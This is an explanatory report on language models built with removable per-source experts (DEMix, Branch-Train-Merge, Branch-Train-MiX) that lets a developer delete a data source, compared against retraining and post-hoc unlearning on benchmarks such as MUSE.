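# Language models with removable experts for separate data sources

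## What it means to give a data source its own part of a model

A large language model learns from text that belongs to many owners, and ordinary training blends all of it into one set of numbers. Some researchers instead build models in which each data source (a body of training text with a known origin or owner) mostly affects a known part of the network, which the developer can later switch off or delete.

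Suppose a newspaper publisher licenses its archive to an AI developer for three years. The developer trains a model on the archive and a lot of other text, then sells access to the model. The two sides can't agree on a price for renewal, and the licence expires. The developer now needs a model that doesn't use the archive, and would rather not pay for a second training run.

Deleting the files from the developer's disks changes nothing in the model, because the archive's effect is now in the parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training adjusts them in small steps. The model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, and a loss function scores the predictions. The usual choice, which *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) sets out, is the negative log-likelihood:

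loss = −Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | all earlier tokens)

The training program calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, then changes the parameter slightly in that direction. A dense model uses all its parameters for all text, so every document can change every parameter.

Logging the archive's training steps and subtracting them at the end does not remove its influence from the model, as Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). Each step starts from the weights that all earlier steps produced, so the later steps would have been different if the model had not trained on the archive.

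### The retrained reference

The clean solution is to retrain the model from scratch without the archive. For a large model, this costs too much to do every time a licence ends, but researchers still use the retrained model as the standard for judging cheaper methods. This report calls it the retrained reference.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define unlearning formally in *Position*. Let R be the training data that remains after the removal. Training is partly random, for instance in the order of the documents, so training on R twice gives slightly different models. The definition therefore compares probability distributions over models. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same distribution as training on R from scratch, and approximate if some chosen distance between the two distributions stays within a tolerance τ. That distance may be based on the models' parameters or only on their behaviour.

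For models with separable parts, a definition based on parameters is easier to check. Removal is exact when the removed data never updated any remaining parameter. It is approximate when the data updated some remaining parameters but the model behaves much as if those updates had never happened.

The reference model, retrained without the removed text, still knows something about that text's subject. *Breaking the Language Model Monolith* (Shi, 2026) describes a benchmark, MUSE, in which the Harry Potter books are the data to remove and fan-written Harry Potter material is the data to keep. The scores below measure how far a model's output overlaps with the true text or answer.

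| Model | Reciting the books | Questions about the books | Questions about the retained text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with a penalty for drift on retained text | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| Task vector | 99.7 | 52.4 | 64.7 |

A model that never trained on the books still scores 28.9 on questions about them, presumably because the fan material contains some of the same information, so removal should not aim for a score of zero. Gradient ascent reaches zero, but the resulting model also scores zero on the retained text. Overshooting also lets an outsider detect the removal with a statistical test, because the altered model assigns the books a lower probability than a model that never saw them would. Only the retrained model passed that test.

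### Why correcting a finished model falls short

The last three rows of the table are examples of post-hoc unlearning, which changes an ordinarily trained model after training so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. Gradient ascent adjusts the model's weights to make the unwanted text less likely. NPO, short for negative preference optimization, treats that text as answers to avoid. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the text, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model.

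Such methods tend to damage neighbouring knowledge. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) applied gradient ascent and NPO to single Wikipedia articles. The model lost facts that also appeared in related articles at about the same rate as facts found only in the target article. For the newspaper, removing one investigation into a polluting company would also weaken what the model learned about environmental regulation from other sources.

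The removed knowledge also comes back. In a relearning test, researchers fine-tune the altered model on a little of the removed data and measure how fast the rest returns. They compare the result with the retrained reference, because that model also learns something from the sample. Ghosal and colleagues found that ten steps of fine-tuning on Harry Potter text reversed removal by NPO. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation by Deeb and Roger in which recovery exceeded 88%, and notes that even fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo the removal.

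The results in *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) suggest that much post-hoc unlearning hides knowledge without erasing it. The researchers trained invented people's personal details into weights they had picked beforehand, then checked whether unlearning methods changed those weights more than others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the most precise existing method scored 0.515 on email addresses. A simple method that was given the true locations scored 0.915, and fewer of the addresses it removed resurfaced after further fine-tuning. For numerical details such as phone numbers, however, the best ordinary method resisted this fine-tuning equally well. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that with sensitive data it may be better to confine memorization to particular modules from the start.

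Post-hoc methods are improving, and the older failures should not be taken to represent the whole field. The method in Luong and Chen's *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) came on average 3.7 times closer to the retrained model than the next-best method on TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious people. A version of NPO that used the update rule from *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) stayed close to the retrained reference throughout a relearning test. Neither result shows whether a post-hoc method could remove the publisher's archive. Luong and Chen's method pulls the weights back toward the values they had before fine-tuning, which a developer can do when the unwanted data arrived in a short final stage. If the archive was spread throughout pretraining, there is no trained version of the model without it to pull back toward.

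### Retraining only the part that needs it

An older idea is to train the system so that each piece of data affects only one part of it. Bourtoule and colleagues called their version SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. They split the data into disjoint shards, trained a separate model on each, and combined the models' answers, in the simplest case by majority vote. They trained each model on one slice of its shard at a time, saving a copy of the weights before each new slice. To remove a data point, they retrained only the model that had used it, starting from the last copy saved before that point was introduced.

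With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a simple dataset of purchases and 2.45 times faster on images of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, it was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from an already trained network recovered most of that lost accuracy. Using more shards reduces the computation needed for each deletion, but, as *SoK* (2026) points out, it also leaves less data for each model and more models to train and maintain.

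Training on isolated shards suits language models poorly, because they gain so much from learning across all their text at once. SISA also has to be in place before training starts, so it can't be applied to a model that already exists. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) lists this among the reasons such methods are impractical today. Removable experts have the same limitation, but they try to avoid the isolation by keeping one shared model and separating only a part of it for each source. If the shard is a whole source, the developer can drop its part without retraining anything.

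### Experts, routers and what a deletion deletes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Inside a layer, each token is represented by a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Attention mixes information between tokens, and then a feedforward network (FFN) processes each token separately. Ghosal and colleagues put their removable parts in the FFNs because earlier studies of how transformers recall facts suggest that much of a model's factual knowledge is stored there.

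A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer has several FFNs side by side, the experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. For a token vector x, the router multiplies x by a matrix with one row per expert, which gives each expert i a score sᵢ. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The router keeps the k experts with the highest weights, rescales those weights so that they again add up to one (call them gᵢ), and the layer's output is the weighted sum of what the chosen experts compute:

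y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), over the k chosen experts

The small models in *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026) follow this recipe with k = 2 and add a bias term to the selection. Large models vary the recipe, as in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which has 896 experts in a layer and selects 16 per token. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes two further experts that process every token.

Developers adopted the design to save computation, not to separate data. Kimi K3 stores 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion, its active parameters, for any one token. The amount of computation depends on the number of active parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that memory use still depends on the total, because all the experts have to be loaded.

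A toy layer has three experts, one each for public web text, the newspaper archive and virology papers. Each token is a vector of 1,000 numbers. Attention has 4 million weights, each expert has 8 million and the router has 3,000, for a total of 28.003 million. With k = 2, each token uses 20.003 million of them.

Suppose a token from a news story gets the scores 1 (public), 2 (archive) and 0 (virology). The softmax weights are 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. The router keeps the archive and public experts and rescales their weights to sum to 1, so the archive expert supplies 73% of the output and the public expert 27%.

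When the licence expires, the developer deletes the archive expert's 8 million weights and its row of 1,000 weights in the router. The same token now has only the scores 1 and 0, so the public expert supplies 73% and the virology expert, which the token did not use before, supplies 27%. The model still runs, but it may never have been trained with this combination of experts on this kind of text. A token that already used the public and virology experts gets exactly the same output from the layer as before, provided that its input vector has not changed. In a deeper layer that vector may well have changed, because attention brings in information from tokens that did use the archive expert.

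Removing the archive's expert and its part of the router leaves the 4 million attention weights, the public expert and the rest of the router in place. If archive documents updated these shared parameters or other sources' modules during training, some of the archive is still in the model.

The toy example also assumes that an "archive expert" exists, which is the hard part. In an ordinary MoE model, the router learns how to divide inputs among the experts, and nothing ties a publisher to a particular expert. The designer has to create that tie, as was done in 2021 for DEMix, the first language model of this kind.

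### Four questions for every design

The designs differ in how they create that tie and in how much they give up for it. Four questions make them comparable.

1. Which parameters could the data update? If the answer is "only those in its own module", deletion is exact in the sense above. There is a less obvious route, however. If the shared parameters train on other text while the archive's module is running, the module alters the predictions and therefore the corrections, even though no archive document ever touches a shared weight. Training the modules apart from each other closes that route.

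2. How small can a source be? A full expert is large. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which has 31.75 billion parameters, a single expert has about 10 million weights in each of 23 layers, or some 230 million altogether. One such expert for each of Wikipedia's roughly six million articles would come to about 1.4 quadrillion parameters, around 500 times the size of Kimi K3. The designer must also choose the sources before training, and a later request may not follow those lines.

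3. What did the researchers measure after removal? A worse score on the removed text is weak evidence, since breaking the model would achieve the same. A comparison with the retrained reference, on both the removed and the retained material, is much better. A relearning test adds a check on whether the knowledge has gone or is merely hard to reach.

4. What did it cost in loss, memory or compute? Many of the results come as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. An average loss of 2.30 gives a perplexity of 10, which means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens; at a loss of 2.40 the perplexity is 11. Lower is better, but the numbers are comparable only between models that split the same text into the same tokens. Memory and compute need separate accounts, because an extra expert always takes up storage but adds computation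 only for the tokens that use it.

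## DEMix layers: one expert for each kind of text

*DEMIX Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first language model with a separate expert for each data source. A developer who trains a dense model and later finds that one kind of training text is full of hate speech has no simple way to stop the model from using that text. The researchers wanted a model whose parts the developer could mix, add or remove after training. They called the design DEMix, short for "domain expert mixture".

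A domain here is a kind of text. Researchers disagree about what separates one kind from another, so the team used a simple marker, the dataset a document came from. The eight datasets total 73.8 billion words: Reddit comments (25 billion), news articles from RealNews (15 billion), US court opinions (10.5 billion), medical papers (9.5 billion), general web pages from WebText (6.5 billion), computer science papers (4.5 billion), Amazon product reviews (2.1 billion) and newswire sentences (0.7 billion).

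### From label to expert

Where an ordinary transformer layer has one feedforward network, a DEMix layer has eight, each as large as the one it replaces. No router learns to choose between them. The document's label d decides, and each expert j gets the weight

gⱼ = 1 if j = d, and 0 otherwise

A court opinion passes through the legal expert in every layer. Training on it updates that expert and the shared parameters but leaves the other seven experts unchanged. The model trains on equal amounts of text from each of the eight datasets, so it goes over the small ones many more times than it goes over Reddit.

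The smallest model in the study uses 125 million parameters for each token but stores 512 million. The largest uses 1.3 billion and stores 7 billion. The extra parameters belong to the seven experts that a given document does not use. In the smallest model, each expert has about 55 million parameters across all layers, which leaves roughly 70 million shared parameters.

The extra experts use more memory but add no training time. Each GPU handles a single dataset, so it exchanges expert updates only with the other GPUs on that dataset. The largest DEMix model ran slightly faster than its dense counterpart.

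### Weighing the experts with Bayes' rule

A user's text arrives without a label, and it may not belong to any of the eight datasets. DEMix then combines the predictions of all the experts:

p(next token | text so far) = Σⱼ p(next token | text so far, expert j) × p(j | text so far)

The weights p(j | text so far) come from Bayes' rule:

p(j | text so far) = p(text so far | expert j) × p(j) / Σᵢ p(text so far | expert i) × p(i)

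An expert that has predicted the text well so far gets more weight in predicting the next token. The term p(j) is the prior, the weight that expert j has before the model processes any text. This weighting needs no trained parameters.

Take a model with three experts and equal priors, partway through a sentence about a virus.

| Expert | Probability it gave the text so far | Weight | Probability it gives "respiratory" next |
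|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers | 8 in a million | 8/13 = 0.615 | 0.20 |
| News | 4 in a million | 4/13 = 0.308 | 0.05 |
| Reddit | 1 in a million | 1/13 = 0.077 | 0.01 |

The combined probability of "respiratory" is 0.615 × 0.20 + 0.308 × 0.05 + 0.077 × 0.01 = 0.139. If the developer deletes the medical expert, the news and Reddit weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and the probability falls to 0.042.

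The priors can differ between experts. In the best-performing version, the team estimated them beforehand from about 100,000 tokens of the same kind of text, then kept them fixed. If the priors in the example were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the medical expert's weight would rise to 0.86 and the probability of "respiratory" to 0.179. Without such a sample, the model can use a running average of its recent weights as the priors, which worked almost as well.

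Calculating the weights requires running the text through the model once with each expert, for up to eight passes. A few experts usually received nearly all the weight, so the developer can skip the others once the weights have settled.

### A lead that shrank with size

Gururangan and colleagues trained every model for about 48 hours and compared DEMix with dense models on the same number of GPUs. The figures are average perplexities on unseen text from the eight datasets. The first column gives the number of parameters used per token when a single expert runs.

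| Parameters in use | Dense | Dense, equal amounts of each dataset | Equal amounts, plus a token naming the dataset | DEMix, using only the labelled expert | DEMix, mixing experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 20.6 | 19.9 | 19.2 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| 350 million | 16.5 | 15.8 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 14.7 |
| 760 million | 14.5 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.2 | 13.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 13.8 | 13.6 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 13.4 |

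At the smallest model size, DEMix with mixing had a perplexity 14% lower than ordinary dense training. At the largest, its perplexity was 3% lower, and about half of that gain came from balancing the datasets, which can also be done with a dense model. A dense model that saw a token naming the dataset at the start of each sequence also reached a perplexity of 13.4, with 1.3 billion parameters to store instead of 7 billion.

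So a developer who did not want to remove anything had little reason to choose DEMix at the largest size tested. GPT-3, released the year before, was already more than a hundred times that size. On text from eight other datasets that the models had not trained on, the largest DEMix model scored 17.0 and the balanced dense model 17.1. The model with the domain token did worse, at 18.0, since none of its eight labels fits unfamiliar text.

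The evidence for a steady decline is weaker than it appears from the table. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) trained both kinds of model again, and DEMix beat a balanced dense model by 8 to 9% at the three smaller sizes and by 3.5% at the largest. They also trained eight copies of the smallest DEMix model from different random starts. The copies' perplexities had a standard deviation of 0.82, far more than the differences of a few tenths at the largest sizes in the original comparison. The largest models in that comparison also trained on about a third less text than the smallest, and each expert got only an eighth of it, so the large experts may have needed more training.

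Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in the conference version of *DEMIX Layers*, also compared DEMix with GShard, an MoE design whose learned router sends each token to two experts. GShard had lower perplexity on the eight datasets at three of the four model sizes, with 12.7 at the largest, where it stored 52.5 billion parameters. DEMix did better on unfamiliar text at every size. GShard's router spread every dataset across nearly all the experts, so deleting an expert would not have removed any particular source.

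Researchers have since developed the simpler alternative of putting a label in the text itself. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web address in front of it during training, which helps an ordinary model learn faster. In the experiments of *Beyond URLs* (2025), a model trained with these addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. Labels don't give the developer a separate expert to delete, so if DEMix has an advantage over these methods in a large model, it must be that its experts can be removed.

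### What happened when an expert was switched off

The removal experiment used the smallest model. For each dataset, the team measured perplexity on that dataset's unseen text with all the experts running, with the dataset's own expert switched off, and in a DEMix model retrained from scratch without the dataset. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the rise in perplexity from switching off the expert as a share of the rise from retraining without the dataset.

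| Dataset | All experts | Expert removed | Retrained without the dataset | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire | 13.7 | 25.5 | 30.4 | 71% |
| Computer science papers | 15.7 | 22.4 | 25.4 | 69% |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 87% |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 | 65% |
| WebText | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 | 142% |
| RealNews | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 | 128% |
| Reddit | 34.4 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 79% |
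| Product reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 | 82% |
| Average | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 | 83% |

On average, switching off the expert raised perplexity by 10.3 points, compared with 12.4 for retraining, so removal produced about 83% of the increase that retraining did. That is a strong result for an operation that takes no computation. But two datasets exceeded 100%, which raised the average above the result for most datasets. For the other six together, the share is 77%.

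The two exceptions are WebText and RealNews, where the model without that dataset's expert did worse than a model that had never trained on the dataset. Gururangan and colleagues concluded from such results that most of what the model learns about a dataset goes into that dataset's expert. On WebText, though, the model without the expert scored 27.3, which misses the target of 25.4 set by the retrained reference.

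Part of the overshoot may come from how the team built the reference. Their computing cluster allotted GPUs in groups of eight, so they trained a model with eight experts instead of seven, using out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg for the eighth. The reference therefore had one more working expert than the model under test, which had seven. The team later found that the WebText expert was the best existing match for Gutenberg text, so a Gutenberg expert could plausibly supply some of what WebText had taught. A reference trained on only the seven datasets would probably have had a somewhat higher perplexity on the missing text, which would lower the 83%.

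Average perplexity also cannot show whether the model still reproduces a particular court opinion, and the team did not run a relearning test. Their removal figures cover only text from the removed dataset, so they don't show how much worse the model became on other text. It probably became somewhat worse on datasets that overlap with the removed one, because the removed expert had been helping with them.

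### Why the team promised no forgetting

Gururangan and colleagues wrote that removing an expert doesn't guarantee that the model has fully forgotten the dataset. About 70 million parameters are shared, and they remain after the expert is deleted. These include the attention layers and the embeddings (the table that turns each token into its first vector), which training on medical papers updated along with the medical expert. The medical papers also indirectly affected the other seven experts, which never processed them in training but learned to work with attention layers the papers had helped shape.

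DEMix removal is approximate by the definitions in the previous section. With its medical expert removed, the model still predicted medical papers better than the retrained reference did (18.6 against 21.9 in the table), as one would expect if the shared parameters had kept some of what they learned from medical text. In the conference version, Gururangan and colleagues warn about the use they first had in mind, since a model may still produce harmful text after the developer removes the expert for it. Nobody had worked out a bound on how likely that is.

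### Text that fits more than one label

Some later designs, including FlexOlmo, address the problem of shared layers by freezing the shared parameters. The datasets also overlap, and freezing the parameters does not address this second limit.

When the largest DEMix model was run on Reddit comments with its experts weighted by Bayes' rule, the Reddit expert received about 80% of the weight, WebText 11% and RealNews 8%. The fixed labels used in training ignored this overlap, which hurt performance on the broad datasets. With only the labelled expert running, perplexity on Reddit was 30.6, against 28.4 for the dense model, and WebText and RealNews were also worse than under dense training. Separate experts did help with text unlike the rest of the collection, lowering perplexity from the dense model's 13.5 to 12.2 on computer science papers and from 14.0 to 12.6 on product reviews. Mixing the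 experts brought Reddit down to 28.1, but WebText and RealNews remained worse than under the dense model.

Overlap between data sources also limits what deleting an expert can achieve. If a news story appears in both a licensed archive and a web crawl, deleting the archive's expert doesn't remove the effect of the web copy. Li and colleagues similarly note that, even though their own models share no parameters, the effect of removing an expert may depend on how much its domain overlaps with the others.

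Most training text today lacks tidy labels like the eight in DEMix, because developers get the bulk of it by crawling the web, with no division into datasets (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025, *Organize the Web*). Sorting by website produces far too many groups. In a sample of 200 billion tokens, Wettig, Lo and colleagues found 14.7 million web domains with no more than a thousand documents each. They instead sorted the pages by topic and by format, with 24 categories of each, and found the two nearly independent. A page about health may be an academic article, a tutorial or a forum thread, so a scheme with one label per document can record only the topic or the format.

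An algorithm can group the documents instead. In *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023) grouped documents by vocabulary and trained an expert on each group. These experts did slightly better than experts trained on documents grouped by source label. The groups only partly matched the labels. Most environmental science papers fell into one group, while computer science papers were spread over several. Such groups are fine for prediction but useless for licensing, because a group defined by vocabulary has no single owner. A newspaper's articles would end up in several groups, and the developer could not remove them without also removing other publishers' text.

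Labelling text by owner creates its own difficulty, because owners' collections differ enormously in size. The original DEMix experiments assumed that each dataset had enough text to give every expert the same amount of training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a successor to DEMix called GRAM, tested DEMix on children's stories divided into four small topics and one large group containing the other 44. Each model's score was the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. DEMix scored 0.18 on the small topics and 0.25 on the large group, while separate models trained on filtered data scored 0.96 on both.

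Roland and colleagues attribute DEMix's poor results to the lack of a feedforward network that all text uses. Without one, each expert has to learn ordinary English for itself, and a small topic has little text to learn it from. This explains the results on small topics better than those on the large group, whose expert trained on most of the stories and still did badly. Something else in the set-up may also have hurt DEMix, and a test by competitors at a 26-million-parameter scale should not settle the matter. Small sources are still a real problem, because a local newspaper's archive, for example, has too little text to train a good full-sized expert.

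### Adding an expert afterwards

A developer can also add a source to a DEMix model after the main training. The developer first runs a sample of the new text through the model to find the expert that predicts it best, copies that expert in every layer, and then trains only the copy on the new text. The shared parameters and the original experts stay frozen, so this training cannot erase what they learned.

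A dense model has no such protection when it is trained further. At the smallest size, further training cut perplexity on the new text by an average of 55% but raised it by 70% on the original eight datasets. At the largest size, the figures were 44% and 21%. Gururangan and colleagues added eight experts to DEMix, training each for at most an hour on eight GPUs. The new sources included COVID-19 research, computer code, tweets and the Gutenberg books. In the largest model, average perplexity fell from 17.0 to 12.5 on the new sources and stayed at 13.4 on the original datasets.

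The team presented this as a way to adapt a model that takes little compute, but it also addresses their concern about forgetting. The new data updates only the expert added for it, so deleting that expert achieves exact removal by returning every parameter of the model to its earlier value.

However, copying an expert makes the new one depend on the original's training data. The COVID-19 expert began as a copy of the medical expert, so its weights still contain information from the medical papers. A developer who later has to remove those papers must also delete the COVID-19 expert or retrain it from a different starting point.

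## Branch-Train-Merge and Branch-Train-MiX: experts trained apart and then joined

Deleting a DEMix expert left traces of its data in the attention layers and embeddings that all the experts shared. In Branch-Train-Merge (BTM), Li and colleagues gave each domain a complete model of its own, with no shared parameters. Their main aim was to make training more efficient. The GPUs training a large model normally exchange updates after every step, and this communication becomes a bottleneck as the number of GPUs grows, but separate models can train without exchanging updates with one another.

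### A whole model for each domain

BTM starts from a seed model, an ordinary language model that has had some general training. The developer copies the seed once for each domain and trains each copy only on that domain's text. To predict the next token, BTM averages the copies' probabilities, with weights from Bayes' rule as in DEMix. The developer can also average the copies' parameters, which gives a single model of the original size that takes less compute to run.

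In the largest experiment, 64 copies with 22.4 billion parameters in total performed as well as a dense model trained with 2.5 times as much compute. When Li and colleagues divided the text at random instead of by domain, the combined model did poorly.

### What the seed model already knows

If the developer deletes the copy trained on the newspaper archive, the other copies are the same as if that copy had never existed, because they never exchanged updates with it. This avoids the indirect influence that the archive could still have in DEMix through the shared attention layers.

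Dropping a copy may not remove all of its source's influence, because every copy starts with the seed model's parameters. If the seed trained on part of the archive, all the remaining copies keep some of the effect. Removal is therefore exact only if neither the seed nor any other copy trained on the source, and Li and colleagues include the condition about the seed in their own guarantee. A developer could meet that condition by training the seed only on text that nobody is likely to withdraw, such as out-of-copyright books. BTM performed well with seeds prepared in different ways, which suggests that this restriction need not reduce performance much, at least at the sizes tested.

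Li and colleagues also tested removal with seeds trained on different collections of text. They dropped a domain's copy and measured perplexity on that domain. Higher perplexity can show that the model has become worse at the domain, but it can't rule out traces of the domain in the seed.

In the 64-domain experiment, later copies started from averages of earlier ones instead of from the original seed, so the earlier domains' data also influenced them. To remove an early domain exactly, the developer would have to delete its copy and retrain every copy descended from it.

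### Joining the copies into one model

A collection of separate models is awkward to turn into an assistant. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, point out that developers can't put it through supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning as a single model. Their method, BTX for short, trains the copies apart in the same way and then joins them:

1. Make three copies of Llama-2 7B, a dense model that Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens.
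2. Train one copy on 201 billion tokens of mathematics, one on 210 billion tokens of code and one on 42 billion tokens of mostly Wikipedia text.
3. In each layer, put the feedforward networks of the three copies and of the original Llama-2 side by side as four experts.
4. Average the four models' attention weights, embeddings and other remaining parameters. The researchers assumed that attention is less specialized by domain than the feedforward networks are.
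5. Add a router that chooses two experts per token, and train the whole model on another 80 billion tokens. About 40% of this text came from the code expert's data, 30% from the mathematics data, 10% from the Wikipedia data and 19% from Llama-2's original training data.

The joined model uses 11.1 billion parameters per token, or 19.7 billion if all four experts run. These figures imply that each expert has about 4.3 billion parameters and that the experts share about 2.4 billion.

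Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared BTX with several ways of training Llama-2 further on the same data. The dense model in the table trained on all the data together. Sparse upcycling builds an MoE model from four identical copies of Llama-2's feedforward networks and trains them jointly from the start. BTM used the same separately trained copies as BTX, without the joint training. The scores are percentages, and the last column averages all twelve tests.

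| Model | Mathematics | Code | World knowledge | Reasoning | Exam questions (MMLU) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2 | 8.6 | 16.8 | 37.4 | 63.3 | 46.1 | 40.7 |
| Dense | 18.3 | 25.8 | 39.6 | 63.3 | 49.8 | 44.5 |
| Sparse upcycling | 28.1 | 34.7 | 34.0 | 62.3 | 51.1 | 46.3 |
| BTM, two copies per prompt | 21.5 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 61.2 | 44.3 | 43.4 |
| BTX | 27.4 | 34.0 | 41.0 | 63.5 | 52.5 | 47.9 |

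Sparse upcycling's average rose to 47.3 when it was roughly matched to BTX on compute instead of data. It trained on 252 billion tokens in 1,007 GPU-days, while BTX trained on 533 billion in 926 GPU-days. Both took just under eight days. BTX's lead was only 0.6 points, so its clearer advantage is training on about twice as much text in the same time.

BTM scored 4.5 points lower than BTX, which roughly indicates how much performance is lost by keeping the models separate. The true loss may be smaller, because BTX trained on 80 billion more tokens. This version of BTM also chose its two copies by comparing the prompt's vocabulary with each copy's training data, which is cruder than weighting them with Bayes' rule.

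### Averaging can be undone, but joint training can't

After step 4, each attention weight is the mean of four numbers. Suppose one weight was 0.50 in Llama-2, 0.58 in the mathematics copy, 0.42 in the code copy and 0.54 in the Wikipedia copy. The average is 0.51. Deleting the mathematics expert doesn't change this number, so some of the effect of the mathematical text stays in the model. But a developer who saved the mathematics copy can subtract it:

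(4 × 0.51 − 0.58) / 3 = 0.487

That is the average of the other three copies, just as if the mathematics copy had never existed.

Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, used this arithmetic to remove data. They fine-tuned a separate model for each task, such as learning from one user's tweets, and merged up to 2,500 of them. To remove a task, they retrain its model to reproduce the same weights, then subtract it from the merged model. With 500 users and plain merging, exact removal took 1/250 of the compute needed to retrain on pooled data. But accuracy fell as the number of merged models grew, and the guarantee of exact removal doesn't cover anything the starting model had already learned. Subtraction also fails for merging rules that compare the models before combining them, because each source then influences how the others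 are merged.

Averaging may also weaken what only one copy has learned. *Fuse to Forget* (Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava, 2023) trained six small models to judge whether film reviews were positive, and taught each a different artificial shortcut. The averaged model lost almost all the shortcuts but kept the skill all six shared. A developer can't rely on averaging to remove a source's influence, because this weakening is only a tendency and BTX then trains the averaged model on the same sources again.

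That joint training makes it impossible to remove a source's influence by deleting its expert. Training on 80 billion tokens at about 4 million per step takes roughly 20,000 updates, each starting from weights that every source has already influenced. The router can also send any token to any expert, so training on a Wikipedia article can update the mathematics expert. If the developer later deletes the Wikipedia expert, the other experts and the shared parameters will still have trained on some 8 billion tokens of Wikipedia data. Llama-2 had almost certainly trained on Wikipedia before the experts were created.

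Updating the experts during joint training seems to have been unnecessary. In a shorter test with 10 billion tokens of joint training and no load balancing (explained below), Sukhbaatar and colleagues froze the experts and trained only the other parameters. The average score was 34.7, against 34.6 when the experts were trained too. With freezing, each expert would have learned only from its own data and Llama-2's training data, although the attention layers and the router would still have learned from every source. The test was much shorter than the full run, so freezing might still lower the score there.

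A developer who saved the separate copies could instead drop one, average the rest and repeat the joint training without the unwanted source. The joint stage took 23% of BTX's compute, so this would take at most about 213 GPU-days. The removal would be exact if neither Llama-2 nor the other copies had used the source. In BTX the copies' data overlapped, since 3% of the mathematics copy's training data came from GitHub. Even so, repeating only the last stage would take far less compute than repeating everything, much as in SISA, though far more than switching off a module.

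### How load balancing affected specialization

Sukhbaatar and colleagues did not test removing an expert, but their record of which experts the router chose gives some idea of what removal would do.

Routers often neglect some experts. An expert that the router never picks gets no training signal, so it has little chance of being picked later. Developers usually counter this with load balancing, a penalty for uneven use that they add to the training loss. BTX used

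penalty = α N Σᵢ uᵢ pᵢ

where N is the number of experts and α was 0.01. For each expert i, pᵢ is its average softmax weight over a batch of text, and uᵢ is its average weight after the router has kept only the top two. If four experts get equal use, the penalty is 0.01 × 4 × 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.01. If one expert gets all the weight, the penalty is 0.04.

Balancing the load across the four experts works against a strict tie between each expert and its source. The code expert's data made up 40% of the joint training mix and the Wikipedia expert's data 10%, so the experts can process equal amounts of text only if some code goes to other experts and the Wikipedia expert processes text from other sources.

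Without load balancing, the model relied heavily on the mathematics expert for every kind of task, and the code expert was "dead", meaning the router hardly ever used it. With load balancing, the code expert became the most used expert for both code and mathematics. The router sent primary-school word problems mostly to the code and general experts, but used the mathematics expert more for harder mathematics problems. It sent factual questions mainly to the Wikipedia expert. Sukhbaatar and colleagues concluded that the experts' specialization "partially remains" after joint training.

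An expert's name is a poor guide to what the model would lose if the developer deleted that expert. In the version without load balancing, deleting the code expert would probably have little effect, even on the model's ability to write code. In the balanced version, the same deletion would probably harm mathematics as well as code. Some of this overlap existed before the joint training. The mathematics copy scored 25.0 on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, while the original Llama-2 scored 12.8.

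### Efficiency gives little reason to keep sources apart

Parallel training gave Sukhbaatar and colleagues a good reason to create domain experts, but they had no reason to keep them separate afterwards, because joint training improved the scores and nobody needed to delete anything. However, joint training requires one developer to have all the data, and some owners won't hand theirs over. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason to avoid joint training in *FLEXOLMO*, which uses BTM and BTX as baselines.

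Later merging methods are mostly designed to improve performance, which sometimes improves separation as a side effect. *BAM! Just Like That* (2024) also keeps each copy's attention layers as experts, because averaging them makes the model worse. This leaves fewer shared parameters, though the method still averages the embeddings and normalization layers. BAR, the design in *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026), returns to averaging shared layers that have diverged. Branch-Train-Stitch, from *BTS* (2025), keeps the expert models whole and connects them through small trained "stitch" layers. *MixtureKit* (2025) criticizes BTX for losing the flexibility of intact experts by taking the models apart.

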